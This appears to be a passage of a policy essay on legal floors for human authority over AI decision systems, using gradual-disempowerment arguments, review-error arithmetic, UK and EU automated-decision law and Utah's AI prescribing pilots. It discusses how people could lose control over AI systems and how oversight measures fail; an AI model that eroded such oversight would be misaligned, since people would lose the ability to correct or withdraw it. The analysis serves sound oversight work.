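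*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in such scenarios and points out that the scenarios all assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The oil comparison also offers some hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a fall in the state's dependence on its citizens if they are in place beforehand. This makes the argument much more useful for identifying a pressure than for predicting the outcome.

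Kulveit and colleagues include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but expect such rules to serve mostly as "stopgaps". They argue that the more value people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and that countries that adopt the rule may fall behind those that do not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with their diagnosis and knows of no good solution. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about evasion, a legal floor should last longer if it requires giving up less value.

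### Does a human reviewer help?

Lawmakers who want to keep people in charge usually require a person to review the AI system's decisions. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. The requirement can also do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and letting the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), Green says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

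Let e be the share of the AI system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

de > f(1 − e).

Suppose the law requires people to review an AI system's decisions on 80,000 benefit claims, and the reviewers correct 30% of the wrong decisions but spoil 2% of the right ones. If the system gets 10% of claims wrong, they correct 2,400 decisions and spoil 1,440. If a better system gets only 4% wrong, the same reviewers correct 960 and spoil 1,536, so the review adds more errors than it removes. With these figures, that happens whenever the system's error rate is below 6.25%. A legislature could therefore be right to require review when the system is new, yet find perhaps two years later that the requirement is making decisions worse.

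Skilled reviewers who look at the evidence themselves can do much better, as radiologists did in the Swedish and German breast screening studies. But many official reviewers see little more than a recommendation and a button to approve it.

Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to want a person involved. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". But someone who approves forty cases an hour has ninety seconds for each and can hardly take real responsibility for them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) criticises American policymakers for assuming that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

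### Doing the work, deciding the case and controlling the system

A floor can protect three kinds of authority, which are easy to confuse because officials have usually held them together.

| Kind of authority | Example in a benefits office | How people could take it back from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performing a task | Checking payslips and drafting a decision | Reassign the work, while trained staff remain |
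| Final say on a case | Approving or refusing one claim | Overturn the decision on appeal |
| Power over the system | Setting the rules, hearing appeals, withdrawing the AI system's delegation | Only by some power outside the system, if one is left |

If an AI system writes the rules and a clerk may not depart from them, the clerk can sign every letter while nobody has real power over the system. An AI system can also decide thousands of claims while people write the rules, hear the appeals and can switch it off.

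Liberties, a European rights group, cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with help from a system that scored claims for risk. But officials handled those cases too, and strict repayment rules turned small errors into ruinous debts. A law giving an official the final say would not have saved many of the parents, who needed somebody to change the rules and take their appeals seriously.

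One objection to separating these kinds of authority, suggested by *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that doing the work is itself a source of power. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can restrain a government when no appeals board could. A floor that protected only rule-making and appeals would let a government replace those soldiers with machines. This is a persuasive reason to reserve some tasks in armies, police forces and prisons for people, even if machines would do them better. The objection applies much less to checking payslips, where a clerk's refusal seldom protects anyone.

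### One benefits office under different floors

Suppose a benefits office handles 80,000 routine cases a year, which take half an hour each, and 20,000 hard ones, which take three hours each. Without AI, the routine cases take 40,000 staff hours and the hard ones take 60,000, for a total of 100,000. An AI system then becomes able to decide the routine cases about as well as the staff do.

| What the law requires of people | Routine cases they work on | Staff hours left |
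|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Decide at least 60% of cases | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Decide at least 70% of cases | 50,000 | 85,000 |
| Decide the hard cases, set the rules, hear appeals and recheck 5% of routine cases | 4,000 | 62,000, before appeals |

If people must decide every case, the office saves no time. Under the 60% rule, the AI system takes 40,000 routine cases, which saves 20,000 hours and leaves 80,000 hours of work. If people keep only the hard cases and control of the system, they spend 60,000 hours on hard cases and 2,000 on rechecks. An extra 2,000 appeals a year, at three hours each, would raise that total to 68,000 hours. This arrangement would take less time than the 60% rule until it led to 6,000 extra appeals a year.

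The 60% rule also has a loophole because it counts cases. The office would comply even if it gave the AI system all 20,000 hard cases and 20,000 routine ones. People would then decide the other 60,000 routine cases in 30,000 hours. The office would save 70,000 hours, but the AI system would decide all the cases that most need judgment. A rule that counted hours would close this loophole but would reward slow work.

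A ratchet clause makes the quota worse. Suppose the manager distrusts the new system and has people decide 70% of cases in its first year. The system does well, but under the ratchet 70% is now the minimum, so the office uses 85,000 hours a year instead of 80,000. A manager who expected this would have started at 60%. A clause meant to keep more decisions with people therefore discourages managers from giving people more cases in the first year, when the office knows least about the system and human decisions are most useful.

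Rechecking 5% of routine cases would show how often the system is wrong, though it would correct few of the errors. If 4% of the system's decisions are wrong, the staff should find about 160 errors among the 4,000 cases they recheck. If the error rate rises to 5%, they should find about 200, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. A rise in errors is harder to detect in small groups. If 800 of the claimants are seasonal farm workers, only about 40 of their cases enter the sample, and a jump in their error rate from 4% to 15% would mean about six errors instead of one or two. The office should therefore recheck a larger share of unusual claims. It should also hide the AI system's answer from the person rechecking, who might otherwise agree with it.

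### How governments have loosened existing rules

European data protection law already sets a floor on human authority over some final decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as consent or the needs of a contract. The ban covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, but not recommending a film.

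Britain kept this ban after Brexit and replaced it on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let a machine decide alone in most cases, but it must tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request. The rules remain tighter for sensitive information, as Slaughter and May note, so an office that decides disability claims from health records would gain much less freedom than one that checks incomes.

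In practice, Britain has moved the human decision from before the outcome to after a complaint. That saves a lot of work but leaves out people who never complain. If 1,600 of the benefits office's claimants were wrongly refused and one in four objected, an official would look at 400 cases and the other 1,200 people would go without their benefits. Rechecks would find only about 60 of those 1,200, but the office would then know that the problem existed. Much of the law is also open to interpretation. Britain's data protection regulator consulted on new guidance until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

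The European Commission proposed a similar change for the EU in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would weaken a ban that has limited exceptions and could make human intervention a formality. Many member states also objected. The governments' compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's April note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the ban and puts a narrower change in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles.

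The change concerns the exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, a bank that employs loan officers can never use this exception, because a person could make the decision. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, rejects that reading and would let the bank automate the decision anyway. Banks and insurers would gain more freedom without any change to the wording of the ban. A public benefits office would gain nothing, because it has no contract with its claimants and would still need a law authorising the automation. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, and according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own.

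#### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's AI office can suspend particular rules for a business that wants to test a product, and in January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the company samples about 10%.

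In October Utah approved another pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI writes new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI therefore has the final say on prescriptions after the first 100 patients, but people can still change or end the arrangement.

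The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office end the trial at any time and for any reason. It also requires the company to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, and to get written approval before changing its plan. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Nolla pilot expires after twelve months unless the parties extend it.

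The early results show both what a reviewer adds and how uncertain that contribution is. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages for the first five months, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Outcome per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | About 655 |
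| The first physician wanted more information, but a second approved | About 43 |
| Neither physician approved | About 22 |
| The AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |

The second physician overruled the first in about two thirds of the disputed renewals, so many of the AI's apparent errors were disagreements between doctors. Physicians also thought 31% of the cases the AI referred to them for clinical reasons had not needed referral. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

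A threshold of 250 cases is good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance that none appears among the first 250 is

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The later sampling therefore matters as much as the early checks. Updates are another difficulty. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians found it too cautious. That may well be an improvement, but physicians would not have checked the tuned version. A careful agreement would restart the count after any change that could affect many decisions.

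The thresholds are set in cases, not months, so supervision does not loosen just because time passes. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months. The state can also tighten the terms during a trial. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record before renewing a prescription. A ratchet on human review would allow only tighter terms, so a company might refuse to begin with close supervision.

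### Is it worse to set the floor too high or too low?

Suppose the benefits office's 60% rule is stricter than it needs to be. Compared with having people keep the hard cases and recheck a sample, it wastes up to 18,000 hours a year. If the legislature takes five years to notice and repeal it, the office will have wasted at most 90,000 hours, less than its staff worked in a year before automation. If the floor is instead too low and people lose the power to change the system, they may have no later vote to correct the mistake. When nobody knows which error is more likely, this is a good reason to start with a floor that is too high.

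As with the unneeded forest reserve, this is a reason to start with a strict floor, but not to make it impossible to lower. Lowering it may be difficult even without a ratchet, because the officials whose jobs it protects will defend it, as the railway unions did in Arkansas.

Caution can also do irreversible harm. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and an AI system would remove only some of those difficulties. But if it prevented even 1% of the roughly 37,500 deaths this implies, a year's unnecessary delay across the country would lead to about 375 deaths that a later change in the law could not undo. The asymmetry is therefore a much better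 argument for keeping power over the system than for requiring a physician to approve each renewal.

People can also lose that power without any law taking it away. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the benefits office needs about 63 people without AI, and 39 if AI takes the other work but people keep the hard cases and the rechecks. If the AI system failed, the office could borrow or train another 24, and its experienced staff could teach them. If AI had taken the hard cases as well, the office would need about 60 more people, and perhaps nobody would still know the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace, which would make the shortage worse. A legal right to withdraw the delegation would then be useless in practice. This is a good reason to leave some cases with people even after AI can handle them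 equally well, though a few thousand a year may be enough.

### Who may lower the floor, and on what evidence?

An agency that saves staff hours by handing work to AI should not decide alone whether to do so, since it gains from every handover and bears little of any wider loss of human influence. The company that sells the AI system has an even clearer interest in the handover. Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. The agency could then adopt the plan only if the public or its representatives approved it.

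That procedure is sensible for a new system that decides people's benefits, but too slow for every small change in who drafts a letter or checks a payslip. A statute could allow only the legislature to give AI the power to set rules, hear final appeals or withdraw a delegation. It could let an independent regulator move tasks and routine decisions to AI, or back to people, after publishing its evidence. Moving them back to people should be at least as quick as moving them to AI.

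Utah's office shows that a flexible regulator can be useful but can also lose trust. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that the commerce department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the limits on who may do what in medicine. Yet the state's medical licensing board said it learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the system was live, and in April it called for the programme's immediate suspension. The office has since formed a working group with the board. Consulting the board first would have taken a few weeks and might have avoided the dispute.

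For routine decisions, the regulator should ask for the error rates of the AI system and the staff on the same cases, with separate figures for groups that might fare worse. The number of successful appeals is also useful, though a low number may mean only that claimants do not know they can appeal. The regulator could also require the office to work without the system for a week each year to show that it still can. The people who assess this evidence need a way to check it without relying on the system under review. Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing AI decisions may come to require more AI, and an agency that can no longer check a system without AI has a reason to keep the floor where it is.

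These measurements cannot settle whether to give up power over the system. An error rate measures how often claims are decided wrongly under the existing rules, but it cannot show what the rules should be or who should be able to change them. A legislature could reasonably let AI decide all 80,000 routine claims because its results were good, and still refuse to let it set the rules for who deserves help.
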